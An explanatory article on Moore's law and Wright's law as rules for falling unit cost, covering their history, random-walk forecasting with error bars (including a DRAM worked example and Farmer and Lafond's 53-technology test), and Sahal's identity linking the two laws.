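# Moore's law as a forecast of unit cost, and its combination with Wright's law

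## What do Moore's law and Wright's law each say about cost?

Moore's law and Wright's law are empirical rules for how the unit cost of a manufactured product falls. Under the general form of Moore's law, unit cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by the same percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles. Theodore Wright published his finding about airplanes in 1936, and Gordon Moore published his about integrated circuits in 1965. Researchers have since fitted both rules to products as different as beer, aluminium and solar panels, often to forecast costs years ahead. A combined model accounts for both time and production.

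"Unit cost" means the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a product. Companies rarely publish their costs, so researchers often use the price instead.

### Moore's argument in 1965

Gordon Moore was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) for the magazine *Electronics*. The article's underlying argument is about cost, though people mostly remember its claim about how many components would fit on a chip. Decades later, in an interview carried by the Sun Journal, Moore said he had wanted readers to see that integrated circuits were "the route to much lower-cost electronics", and that the accuracy of his plot had not been the main aim.

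A component is a basic circuit part, such as a transistor, resistor or diode. For a simple circuit, cost per component is nearly inversely proportional to the number of components, because the same piece of semiconductor in the same package holds more of them. But a more crowded circuit is more likely to contain a defect, so the yield (the share of chips that work) drops, and the cost of the defective chips is spread over fewer working ones. Cost per component therefore falls as designers add components, reaches a minimum and then rises. Moore estimated that in 1965 the minimum was at 50 components per circuit.

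Moore expected the number of components per circuit that minimises the cost of each component to reach about 1,000 by 1970, provided manufacturers could make such circuits in moderate quantities. He expected each component to cost "only a tenth of the present cost" by then. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and he saw no reason why it should not keep nearly that pace for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

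The evidence for the doubling was thin. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through five points from 1959 to 1964. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), he recalled that the points fell close to a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, and that he simply extended it. The line starts from a single transistor in 1959, which becomes 65,536 after sixteen yearly doublings.

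Moore had an engineering reason to think the costs would follow. In 1965, packaging cost far more than the semiconductor inside it, so nobody had much incentive to improve yields, and Moore thought that improving them needed only engineering effort and no new science.

### The 1975 revision

Ten years later Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, broke this growth into its sources in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). Yearly doubling since 1959 implied a 65,000-fold rise in components per chip. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines with narrower gaps between them for about 32. Together these give a factor of 640, which left about 100 for what he called circuit and device cleverness, such as wasting less of the surface on wiring and on isolating one component from the next.

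Moore saw limited room for further gains from clever design. The charge-coupled device, a new type of memory chip, already packed its components about as tightly as was practical, and he allowed for a further factor of four at most. He saw no such limit near for chip size or line width. He therefore expected growth in the number of components per chip to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the 1970s, and the two-year figure is the one people came to use.

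Moore's 1965 and 1975 papers plot different quantities, which matters for forecasting cost. The 1965 paper plots the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest, so the number is defined by cost. The 1975 paper plots the number of components on the most complex chips on the market, which are not necessarily the cheapest per component.

### From transistor counts to cost per transistor

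Cost per transistor is the cost of a chip divided by the number of transistors on it, so it falls at the growth rate of the transistor count minus the growth rate of the cost of a chip. (Both are continuous rates, defined below.) If the count doubles every two years and the cost of a chip stays constant, the cost per transistor halves every two years. If the cost of a chip also doubles every two years, the cost per transistor stays the same.

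A claim about transistor counts can forecast unit cost only with an assumption about what chips cost. Intel's *Press Kit* on Moore's law includes one, defining the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

Moore's 1965 projection has the cost of the best-value chip doubling in five years rather than staying constant, because the chip would have twenty times the components at a tenth of the cost each. He therefore forecast that cost per component would fall slightly more slowly than complexity would rise. For the years before 1965, the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* has cost per component falling at almost the same rate as complexity rose. In 1975 Moore reported that cost per function had dropped several thousand-fold. Complexity had risen 65,000-fold, so the most complex chip of 1975 would have cost roughly ten or twenty times as much as the first device,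 though the comparison is loose because he gave only a round figure for cost.

### The general form

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, use "Moore's law" for a statement that has nothing in particular to do with chips: the cost of a given technology falls exponentially with time. As a formula,

C = C0·exp(−m·t)

where C is unit cost, C0 is unit cost at the starting date, t is the number of years since then and m is a constant that sets how fast cost falls. They point out that beer production and offshore gas pipelines follow the same form as information technology, only with a much smaller m.

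People quote the speed of a decline in three ways that are easy to confuse. The constant m is a continuous rate. The yearly decline is 1 − exp(−m), expressed as a percentage. The halving time is ln 2 / m, or about 0.69/m years.

In 1965, Moore projected that cost would fall to a tenth in five years. If cost falls as exp(−mt), with t in years, then exp(−5m) = 0.1, so m = ln 10 / 5, or about 0.46. The yearly decline is 1 − exp(−0.46), which is about 37%, not 46%, and cost halves about every year and a half. For slow technologies, m is close to the yearly decline, so m = 0.05 is a fall of 4.9% a year. In the later version of the law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years at a constant cost per chip, so m is about 0.35 and the cost per transistor falls about 29% a year.

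Time is the only variable in the Moore's law formula. The formula omits production, research spending and demand, which is why Nagy and colleagues describe the progress it postulates as "inexorable".

### Wright's airplanes

Theodore Wright was director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. He began to study how cost varies with quantity in 1922, according to Colasuonno's *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967), and published the results in 1936. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, the mass production of cars and the dream of a family airplane seem to have inspired the work. Wright plotted cost, or parts of it such as labour, against the airplane's place in the production sequence (first, second, hundredth). The curves dropped steeply and then flattened out, but they became straight lines when he redrew them with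 logarithmic scales on both axes.

A straight line on such a chart is a power law, which is the form Wright's law takes today:

C = B·Z^(−w)

Here Z is cumulative production (all units made up to a given date), B is the cost of the first unit, and w sets how strongly cost responds to production. Each doubling of Z multiplies cost by 2^(−w), so cost falls by the fraction 1 − 2^(−w), called the learning rate.

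Wright's own exponent was about a third. *An Airframe Production Function*, a study from the research organisation RAND, calls the resulting curve both the "Minus One-third Curve" and the "Eighty Per Cent Curve". With w = 0.33, 2^(−0.33) is 0.796, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost to about 80% of its previous level, a learning rate of about 20%. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, gives the example of airplanes, where the eighth takes 80% as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. The older literature names a curve by the percentage of cost that remains after a doubling, so an "80 per cent curve" has a learning rate of 20%. Cost falls quickly at first because early doublings require few additional units. With this exponent, cumulative production must rise about a thousandfold to cut cost to a tenth.

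Mishina reports that one of the two data series in Wright's 1936 study had fewer than 150 airplanes and the other fewer than 40. Yet Wright described the line for total cost as changing slope at the 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th airplane, which Colasuonno reads as four straight segments. Most of that line must have been extrapolated. Wright also assumed that nobody made major changes to the design during production.

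Wright measured the average cost of all airplanes built so far, whereas most later work uses the cost of the current unit. The GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of a cost-estimating guide from the US Government Accountability Office, gives an example with a 10% learning rate. If the first 10 units cost $100 each on average, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. Twenty units at $90 come to $1,800, of which the first ten took $1,000, so units 11 to 20 cost $80 each on average. By the same reasoning, units 21 to 40 average $72. The newer units cost less than the running average, but their cost falls by the same 10% per doubling. When the running average follows B·Z^(−w), the cost of the latest unit is close to (1 − w)·B·Z^(−w) once Z is large. Because the learning rate is the same, either measure works for most forecasting purposes, provided the two kinds of data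 aren't mixed.

Wright avoided the word "learning", as Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*. His reasons for the decline in cost included workers becoming more proficient, machine set-up time being spread over more airplanes, and better tooling that allowed less skilled labour. Mishina observes that these closely match the reasons Adam Smith gave in 1776 for the productivity of a pin factory. Smith was explaining the advantages of large-scale production, which a factory can have on the day it opens. By Thompson's count, only one of Wright's explanations clearly involves an organisation learning, and the others fit ordinary economies of scale just as well. Wright may not even have meant to identify cumulative production as the cause. Mishina thinks he was quite possibly indifferent between total output and the rate of output, and had little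 choice but to use total output, because factories built airplanes too slowly and in too small numbers for a weekly or monthly rate to mean much.

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) says that Wright's law originally concerned one model of airplane made at one plant, whereas researchers now fit it to the worldwide output of whole industries. In the 1960s the Boston Consulting Group sold it to companies as the "experience curve", claiming that all costs fall 20–30% with each doubling of cumulative production, with no apparent limit. Thompson accepts the relationship between cost and cumulative production, one of the best-documented regularities in economics, but finds too little direct evidence for the strategic conclusions that consultants drew from it.

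### A cost at a date, or a cost at a production total

Moore's law gives the unit cost at a given date, while Wright's law gives it at a given level of cumulative production, regardless of the date.

Suppose a product costs $100 today and 1,000 units have been made so far. Let m = 0.23, so that under Moore's law the cost falls about 20% a year, and w = 0.33, so that under Wright's law it falls about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. The forecast for three years from now depends on which law is used and, under Wright's law, on how many more units are made by then.

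| Units made in the next three years | Cumulative production after three years | Cost under Moore's law | Cost under Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $50 | $100 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | $50 | $80 |
| 7,000 | 8,000 | $50 | $50 |
| 15,000 | 16,000 | $50 | $40 |

The forecasts agree when cumulative production reaches 8,000, meaning it has doubled every year. Such steady growth makes the two laws hard to tell apart, a relation known as Sahal's identity. Otherwise the forecasts differ, most of all when production stops.

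Moore's law forecasts cost from the date alone, so it can't show whether a large order would bring the price down. The economist Kenneth Arrow disliked trends in time for this reason. At the start of his 1962 paper on learning by doing, he called trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance" and added that they are not policy variables, as *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics* recounts. Wright's law can predict the effect of a large order, and governments have used it to justify support for young industries. But to forecast the cost at a given date with Wright's law, a forecaster must first forecast production.

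### Why the charts have logarithmic scales

Taking logarithms turns both formulas into straight lines:

ln C = ln C0 − m·t

ln C = ln B − w·ln Z

Moore's law plots as a straight line when the cost axis is logarithmic, and Wright's law does when both axes are. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, so a fall from $100 to $50 takes up as much room as a fall from $2 to $1. This suits laws about constant percentages, and it lets one chart show the whole history of a product whose cost has dropped a thousandfold. The slope of the line is m for Moore's law and w for Wright's law, and a forecaster can find it with linear regression. Hirschmann recommended the double logarithmic chart to managers because a straight line is easier to draw and extend.

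Logarithmic axes can make large errors look small. On a chart ten centimetres high that covers five factors of ten, a point three millimetres off the line is off by about 40%, but it will look like a good fit. A straight line also doesn't explain why the relationship holds. Mishina points out that the only justifications for the power-law form were convenience of calculation and, later, a good fit to the data.

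### What counts as one unit

Both laws require a unit that stays the same while its cost changes, but most products change in other ways too. Computers, for example, vary in speed, storage capacity and size as well as price. Even transistors have changed. Nagy and colleagues note that a transistor in a modern integrated circuit may perform quite differently from the separate transistors used in the past. They use unit cost anyway because it is the only measure that applies across many technologies. To reduce the problem, they kept only data sets in which the functional unit stayed the same over the years covered.

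If each unit gets better while its cost falls, unit cost understates the progress. Unit cost can even rise while the product improves. Lafond and colleagues cite research on Indian firms in which sectors that spend heavily on research tended to show negative learning rates, meaning that unit cost rose as production accumulated. One possible explanation is that the research went into better products, which cost more to make.

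Airplane makers had the same problem early on. Bombers and trainers are not comparable units, so analysts compared labour hours per pound of airframe. But a heavy airframe generally needs fewer hours per pound than a light one, and combat planes need more than trainers. Colasuonno also explains that the standard definition of airframe weight left out equipment the government supplied, while the labour hours included time spent installing some of it.

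## How is a cost forecast for a given date made from Moore's law, and how uncertain is it?

To forecast a cost from Moore's law, a forecaster estimates m, the yearly rate of decline, from past prices and assumes it will continue. Prices never fall by exactly the same percentage every year, so the forecaster also needs an assumption about how they stray from the trend. The two common assumptions often lead to similar central forecasts but very different error bars.

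### A straight line or a random walk

The traditional method is to fit a straight line through the logarithm of cost by linear regression:

ln C(t) = ln C0 − m·t + e(t)

The term e(t) is a random shock, the distance of log cost above or below the line in year t. The forecast for a future date is the point on the line at that date. In this model one year's shock has no effect on the next year's cost, so even if cost is far above the line this year, the forecast for next year is still on the line.

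The alternative is a random walk with drift:

ln C(t) = ln C(t−1) − m + e(t)

Log cost changes each year by a random shock plus a constant drift of −m, which is negative when cost falls. The forecast of log cost τ years ahead is its latest value minus mτ. Each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so every shock carries forward in full, and after t years log cost includes the sum of all t shocks.

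Suppose a product costs $100 and its price has fallen by 10% a year for decades. Next year a shortage raises the price to $135 instead of the $90 expected from the trend. One unusual year hardly changes an average over decades, so the estimated decline is still about 10% a year in both models. The straight line gives a forecast of $81 for the year after, the same as without the shortage. The random walk gives $121.50, and its forecasts for all later years are also 50% above the line.

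Real shocks can be temporary or permanent. A strike raises the price for a while, whereas a better manufacturing process lowers the cost of every later unit. Statistical tests can tell the two models apart, but they need long records, and the cost histories that Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected in *How predictable is technological progress?* often have only 15 or 20 yearly points. Farmer and Lafond judged the models mainly by forecast accuracy and preferred the random walk.

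### Why the choice matters for error bars

If a forecaster knew the true trend exactly, the error of a straight-line forecast would be a single year's shock, no matter how many years ahead the forecast was made. The error of a random-walk forecast would be the sum of the shocks in all those years, so its variance would grow in proportion to the number of years.

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the trend. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that this adds a term that grows with the square of the horizon in both models. For the straight line, that term is tiny at ordinary horizons. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, give its forecast variance as approximately

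σ²·(1 + 4/N + 12τ/N² + 12τ²/N³)

where N is the number of data points and σ² is the variance of the scatter around the line. With 37 yearly prices, the variance is 1.12σ² for a forecast one year ahead and 1.16σ² for five years ahead, so the error bars hardly widen. For a random walk fitted to the same 37 prices, the variance rises more than fivefold over the same four years.

Choosing the wrong model can therefore make the error bars much too narrow or much too wide. Clements and Hendry simulated random walks of 100 periods with growth of 2.5% per period and shocks of 5%, and fitted straight lines to them. The standard formula put the typical error in the estimated growth rate at 0.04 percentage points, but the estimates actually varied by 0.51 points, about twelve times as much. They also fitted random walks to data scattered around a straight line. In that case the formula gave 0.71 points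 when the true figure was 0.07, so the error bars were ten times too wide.

The simulations also showed that when shocks accumulate, a straight line loses the most accuracy relative to the random walk at short horizons. With 200 data points, its mean squared error one period ahead was about 28 times that of the random walk, because the latest price may be far from the line. At very long horizons the ratio fell to about 1.2. For the UK's net national income between 1870 and 1993, the plain straight line was the least accurate of four models up to about 50 years ahead. Beyond that, straight lines did better than the random walk, but few forecasts reached so far.

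### The forecast variance

The error of a random-walk forecast has a simple formula. Let n be the number of yearly changes in log cost that the forecaster uses, and let m̂ be the estimate of m, which is the average yearly fall over those changes. Each change starts where the previous one ended, so the prices in between cancel out:

m̂ = (ln C(t−n) − ln C(t)) / n

Only the first and last prices affect the estimate. This makes it easy to calculate, but if either price is unusual, it will distort the forecast.

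The forecast for τ years ahead is ln C(t) − m̂·τ. The actual log cost will be ln C(t) − m·τ plus the shocks of the next τ years. Subtracting the forecast from the actual value gives the error:

error = τ·(m̂ − m) + e(t+1) + … + e(t+τ)

Assume that the shocks are independent and that all come from a normal distribution with standard deviation K, the volatility. The sum of τ future shocks then has variance K²·τ. The estimate m̂ is an average of n changes, so its variance is K²/n, and multiplying the estimation error by τ multiplies its variance by τ². The estimation error comes from past shocks only, so it is independent of the future ones and the two variances add up:

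forecast variance = K²·(τ + τ²/n)

The τ term comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew m exactly. The τ²/n term comes from the error in the estimated yearly drift. This error repeats every year, so its effect on log cost grows in proportion to the horizon.

The future shocks and the drift error contribute equally to the variance when the forecast horizon τ, in years, equals the number of yearly changes in the record. At shorter horizons the future shocks matter more, and the error bars widen roughly in proportion to the square root of τ. At longer horizons the drift error matters more, and they widen roughly in proportion to τ. A forecast 20 years ahead has a variance of 100K² with five yearly changes and 45K² with sixteen.

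The forecaster must also estimate K from the same n changes, which adds some uncertainty. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails. With five changes, a 95% range extends 2.78 estimated standard deviations on either side of the central forecast, compared with 1.96 under the normal distribution. With 36 changes it extends 2.03, so the normal distribution is close enough.

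### An example with memory chips

DRAM is the chip computers use as their main working memory. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used 37 years of DRAM data to calculate a drift of −0.446 a year and a volatility K of 0.383. This drift is a price fall of about 36% a year, which makes the price about nine million times lower after the 36 yearly changes.

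For a forecast five years ahead, the central value is exp(−0.446 × 5) = exp(−2.23), or about 11% of the starting price. The variance is

0.383² × (5 + 25/36) = 0.1467 × 5.694 = 0.835

and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.914. A 95% range extends 1.96 × 0.914 = 1.79 either side of the central forecast in log cost. Since exp(1.79) is about 6, the price in five years could plausibly be six times the central forecast or a sixth of it. That is a range from about 1.8% to 64.5% of the starting price.

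This range is wide, but the cost of DRAM is fairly certain to fall. Under these assumptions, the chance that it would be higher after five years than at the start is below 1%.

More data would not narrow the range much, because future shocks account for 88% of the variance. With twice as many yearly changes, the factor of 6 would fall only to about 5.7. The drift is also uncertain, despite the long record. Its standard error is 0.383/√36, or 0.064, so the true yearly decline could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 44%.

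The central forecast of 11% is a median, so the price is as likely to end up above it as below it. The mean is higher, at about 16%, because a price can exceed the median by much more than it can fall short of it. Someone budgeting for many such purchases would need the mean. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median, partly because it does not require an estimate of the volatility.

### The test on 53 technologies

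The variance formula rests on simple assumptions, so Farmer and Lafond tested it by hindcasting. For each technology they chose a past date, fitted the random walk to the years just before it, and compared the forecasts for later years with the actual costs. Their study began a decade of work on such models, which *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) synthesises.

Most of the data came from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which Nagy and collaborators had gathered from published work, mainly based on availability. After removing near-duplicates, Farmer and Lafond had 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy, household appliances and food. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, using a one-sided test at the 10% level. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity,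 whose cost rose.

This selection makes the test somewhat easier than real forecasting, because it uses each technology's whole record, and a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which costs would keep falling. But the data also have flaws that probably make the forecasts look worse. Some series record prices instead of costs, and products such as television sets became much better over the years.

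Farmer and Lafond fitted the model to only the five most recent yearly changes. They chose this short window to make as many forecasts as possible, and did not recommend it for real use. They made 8,212 forecasts, covering every possible starting year and horizon, of which 6,391 looked at most 20 years ahead. Long records provide far more forecasts than short ones. By their counting rule, US milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391. But the results were similar when they gave every technology equal weight or left out a random half of the technologies.

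An error of 20% would be large for milk and small for DRAM, so the raw errors are not comparable. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the volatility estimated from that technology's five-change window, and then by √(τ + τ²/n) to allow for the horizon. If the model is right, the rescaled errors should follow the same Student's t distribution for every technology and horizon. A forecaster could then use the errors from dozens of technologies to judge the reliability of a forecast for one.

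The mean squared errors grew with the horizon roughly as τ + τ²/n, but they were about twice as large as the formula predicts for independent shocks.

### Correcting for autocorrelated shocks

Farmer and Lafond's explanation is that the shocks are autocorrelated, meaning that a year in which cost falls unusually fast tends to be followed by another. Such shocks cancel each other out less than independent ones do, so the forecast errors are larger. Some of the autocorrelation may arise because a yearly price is usually an average over the year, and averaging a random walk in this way makes its successive changes correlated.

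To model it, Farmer and Lafond let part of each year's new shock carry over into the next year:

e(t) = v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

Here v(t) is the new shock in year t, independent of all the others, and θ is the share that carries over. K is still the standard deviation of e(t). The forecast variance becomes

K²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(n−1)/n + θ²)·(τ + τ²/n) − 2θ]

With θ = 0 this is the original formula. When n and τ are both large, it is close to the original variance multiplied by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). Lafond and colleagues derived this approximation for Wright's law, and it also works here.

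Farmer and Lafond estimated θ in two ways. For one estimate, they calculated θ separately for each technology, left out eight implausible values near 1 or −1, and took a weighted average, which gave 0.25. For the other, they looked for the value that would produce errors as large as those they had observed, which gave 0.63. The shortcut multiplies the variance by about 1.5 for θ = 0.25 and 1.9 for θ = 0.63.

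They then compared the collapsed errors with the predicted distribution. To see how large a mismatch chance alone would produce, they simulated 10,000 copies of the data set and repeated the forecasts on each. With θ = 0.63, between 16% and 21% of the copies fitted worse than the real data, depending on how they measured the mismatch, so the real data are compatible with the model. With θ = 0.25, only about 1% or less of the copies fitted worse.

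Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the size of the errors, so the match in average size does not confirm the model. That single value also matched the errors at nearly every horizon from one to twenty years, and the shape of the distribution fits too. These two results are more informative. The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 is a reason for some doubt, since the higher value may be making up for something the model leaves out, such as drifts that change over time. Farmer and Lafond think θ probably varies between technologies, and say their series are too short to settle whether the model is correctly specified. In later work, Lafond and colleagues used an average θ of 0.23 for Moore's law.

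For DRAM, the choice of θ matters most for forecasts several years ahead. The table gives the median and the 95% range, calculated from the normal distribution, as percentages of the starting price.

| Years ahead | Median | Range with independent shocks | Range with θ = 0.25 | Range with θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 30–137% | 30–137% | 30–137% |
| 5 | 11% | 1.8–64.5% | 1.3–88% | 1.0–113% |
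| 10 | 1.2% | 0.08–17% | 0.05–28% | 0.03–43% |

With θ = 0.63, the range for five years ahead includes prices above the starting price, and the chance of a price that high rises from below 1% to about 3%. The medians stay the same because the correction changes only the error bars. Farmer and Lafond also tried using the autocorrelation to improve the central forecasts, but this reduced the errors by only a few percent, even one year ahead.

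### How the random walk performed

Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average than the straight line, especially at short horizons. Nagy and colleagues had fitted straight lines to a similar data set, and their short-term forecasts were less accurate on average, as expected from simulations by Clements and Hendry in which the straight line did worst one period ahead. Nagy and colleagues also had to make special assumptions to pool errors from different horizons, because there was no natural way to do it with straight lines.

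At long horizons, costs tended to fall slightly less than the model predicted. Up to 11 years ahead, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Beyond that there is some evidence of a real bias, though it comes from fewer forecasts and fewer technologies.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors fell steadily as they lengthened the window of past data from four yearly changes to sixteen, about as much as one would expect if each technology's drift and volatility stayed constant. If drifts had changed often, old data would have misled the forecasts and a shorter window would have done better. Farmer and Lafond used all 33 yearly changes they had to forecast solar module prices.

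### Faster technologies are more volatile

Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond fitted the relation

K = 0.02 + 0.76·m

which explains 87% of the variation in volatility across the 53 technologies. US milk has an m of 0.02 and a K of 0.02. For transistors the values are 0.50 and 0.24, and for DNA sequencing 0.84 and 0.83. A handful of very fast technologies have a strong influence on this line. When Farmer and Lafond fitted the relation on logarithmic scales, which reduces that influence, it explained 73% of the variation, and volatility rose a little less than in proportion to the rate of improvement.

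They knew of no reason to expect this in advance. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

A fast-improving technology has a much wider range of possible future prices than a slow one, but it is no harder to forecast whether its price will fall. That difficulty depends on the ratio of m to K, which is about 1.2 for DRAM and about 0.9 for milk, even though DRAM's price falls more than twenty times as fast.

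### Trend breaks

Sometimes the trend itself changes. Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in their data, which they neither modeled nor removed. Many of their hindcasts ran through a break, so the errors are part of the distribution they measured, and breaks may be one reason they needed a θ as high as 0.63. They concluded that breaks do happen, but are not large or frequent enough to make forecasting useless.

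Clements and Hendry think breaks are probably a main cause of failed economic forecasts. They note that models that carry past shocks forward cope better with breaks if the forecaster keeps updating the starting point. After a sudden jump in price, a random-walk forecast starts from the new level the following year, while a straight line fitted to the whole record stays near the old level for years.

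The evidence on breaks comes from technologies that became significantly cheaper over their whole record. A technology whose cost fell for some years and then rose for just as long would probably have failed the selection test, so its errors would not be in the sample. Farmer and Lafond's error bars therefore suit a technology that a forecaster has good reason to think will keep improving, but are probably too narrow for one whose improvement may stop.

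## Why do the two laws usually give the same forecast?

Moore's law and Wright's law give nearly the same forecast for most products because cumulative production has usually grown by a fairly constant percentage each year. If cumulative production doubles every three years, then a 20% fall in cost with each doubling is also a 20% fall every three years, and a cost history that fits one law also fits the other.

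### Sahal's identity

The political scientist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, as Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* recounts. His argument assumes that cost falls exponentially with time and that cumulative production grows exponentially with time:

C = C0·exp(−m·t)

Z = Z0·exp(g·t)

Here Z0 is cumulative production at the starting date and g is its yearly growth rate, a continuous rate like m. The second equation gives the date at which production reaches any given total:

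t = ln(Z/Z0) / g

Substituting this for t in the first equation eliminates time:

C = C0·exp(−(m/g)·ln(Z/Z0)) = C0·(Z/Z0)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law, C = B·Z^(−w), with w = m/g and B = C0·Z0^(m/g).

Conversely, if Wright's law holds and cumulative production grows at rate g, cost falls exponentially with time at the rate m = w·g. Ferioli and van der Zwaan (2009), in *Learning in Times of Change*, found that simple exponentials describe both the growth and the falling cost of many energy technologies, and that together these are in effect equivalent to the learning curve.

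Since w is a ratio, it depends on how fast production grows as well as on how fast cost falls. With m = 0.10 and g = 0.30, w is a third and the learning rate is about 21%. If production had grown half as fast while cost fell at the same rate, w would be two thirds and the learning rate 37%. US milk is an extreme case, for which Lafond and colleagues fitted a w of 2.59. This means that cost falls by 83% with each doubling of cumulative production, but cumulative production grew by only 0.7% a year, so a doubling takes about a century.

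Two forecasts that agree for this reason do not confirm each other, because both extend the same trends. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) found in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* that the cost per kilowatt of building a US coal plant fell by a factor of 5.4 between 1902 and 1970. It then rose until 1990, partly because of pollution controls. Either law, fitted in 1970, would have forecast further falls.

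### Checking the identity

Nagy and colleagues tested the identity w = m/g on 62 technologies. For each one, they fitted separate straight lines to log cost against time, log cumulative production against time, and log cost against log cumulative production. The slopes of the first two lines give m/g, and the slope of the third gives w. When w is plotted against m/g, the technologies cluster tightly along the line where the two are equal.

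Lafond and colleagues repeated the test on 51 technologies, using yearly changes instead of levels. They took m and g as the average yearly changes in log cost and log cumulative production, and found w by regressing the yearly changes in log cost on those in log cumulative production. The table shows some of their results.

| Product | m | g | m/g | Fitted w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
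| DRAM | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Ethylene | 0.060 | 0.114 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | 0.293 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The identity holds for both transistors and ethylene, a bulk chemical, even though they improved at very different speeds. But a close match is almost inevitable when cumulative production grows steadily, whatever makes cost fall. The match is therefore mainly evidence of steady growth, and it can't show which law is right.

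The sample also favours products whose production grew steadily. Most of the data come from published experience curves, which people tend to draw for products with growing markets. Lafond and colleagues left out electric ranges, whose production had not grown.

### Why some products fit badly

Wind turbines and laser diodes fit badly because their production grew erratically. The reason lies in how the regression calculates w. Let x be the yearly change in log cumulative production and y the yearly change in log cost. The fitted slope is

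ŵ = −Σxy / Σx²

with both sums over all the years in the record. Dividing the top and bottom by the number of years gives

ŵ = (m·g − cov(x, y)) / (g² + s²)

where s is the standard deviation of x, and cov(x, y) is the covariance, which is negative if cost falls faster in years when cumulative production grows faster.

If growth is perfectly steady, s and the covariance are both zero, and ŵ is exactly m/g. If growth varies and cost follows Wright's law, cost falls faster in the years of fast growth, by just enough to keep ŵ near m/g. If growth varies but cost falls with time regardless of production, the covariance is near zero, and ŵ shrinks to about (m/g)/(1 + s²/g²).

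For wind turbines, s was 0.337 and g was 0.357, so the variation in the growth rate was almost as large as its average. The next table compares the fitted w with both possibilities for five products with erratic growth, using the values that Lafond and colleagues published.

| Product | w expected under Wright's law (m/g) | w expected if cost depends on time alone | Fitted w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium sponge | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
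| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Polystyrene | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Primary magnesium | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Wind turbines | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The fitted w for titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal, is close to the value Wright's law predicts. Polystyrene's is below the value for time alone, and the other three are in between. These results are not decisive because the records are short and noisy. For wind turbines, the standard error of the fitted w is about 0.024, so the estimate is compatible with both 0.11 and 0.06. Only titanium sponge is more than two standard errors from the time-only value, and no product is that far from m/g. Even a clear match with Wright's law would not establish the direction of cause, since lower prices can also increase sales.

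### Why cumulative production grows smoothly

Yearly production often fluctuates, but cumulative production usually grows smoothly because it is a sum over all past years. When it grows at a steady rate g, the latest year's output is always the same share of the total, 1 − exp(−g). With g = 0.1 that share is about 9.5%, so a year in which output is 20% above trend puts cumulative production only about 1.9% above trend.

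The effect has a simple approximate form when the shocks are small. The growth of cumulative production in any year is a weighted average of its own growth the year before and this year's growth in yearly production:

growth of Z this year ≈ exp(−g) × (growth of Z last year) + (1 − exp(−g)) × (growth of Q this year)

With g = 0.1, the weights are about 0.905 and 0.095. An unexpected change in one year's production therefore changes the growth rate of cumulative production only a little, and the effect fades over the following years.

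Suppose that yearly production follows a random walk with drift g, and that its growth has independent shocks with standard deviation σ. The variance of the growth of Z, written V, then settles at the level where the weighted average reproduces it:

V = exp(−2g)·V + (1 − exp(−g))²·σ²

Solving for V gives

V = σ²·(1 − exp(−g)) / (1 + exp(−g)) = σ²·tanh(g/2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to its argument when the argument is small and never exceeds 1. Cumulative production is therefore always less volatile than yearly production, but its long-run average growth rate is the same. Lafond and colleagues first derived this result by a longer method. Zadourian and Klümper (2017) later derived it from the full probability distribution in *Exact probability distribution function for the volatility of cumulative production*.

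If yearly production grows by 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (g = 0.10 and σ = 0.20), it shrinks in about three years out of ten. Cumulative production also grows by 10% on average, but the variance of its growth is only V = 0.04 × tanh(0.05) = 0.0020, which is a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. On a logarithmic chart, cumulative production therefore looks like a nearly straight line.

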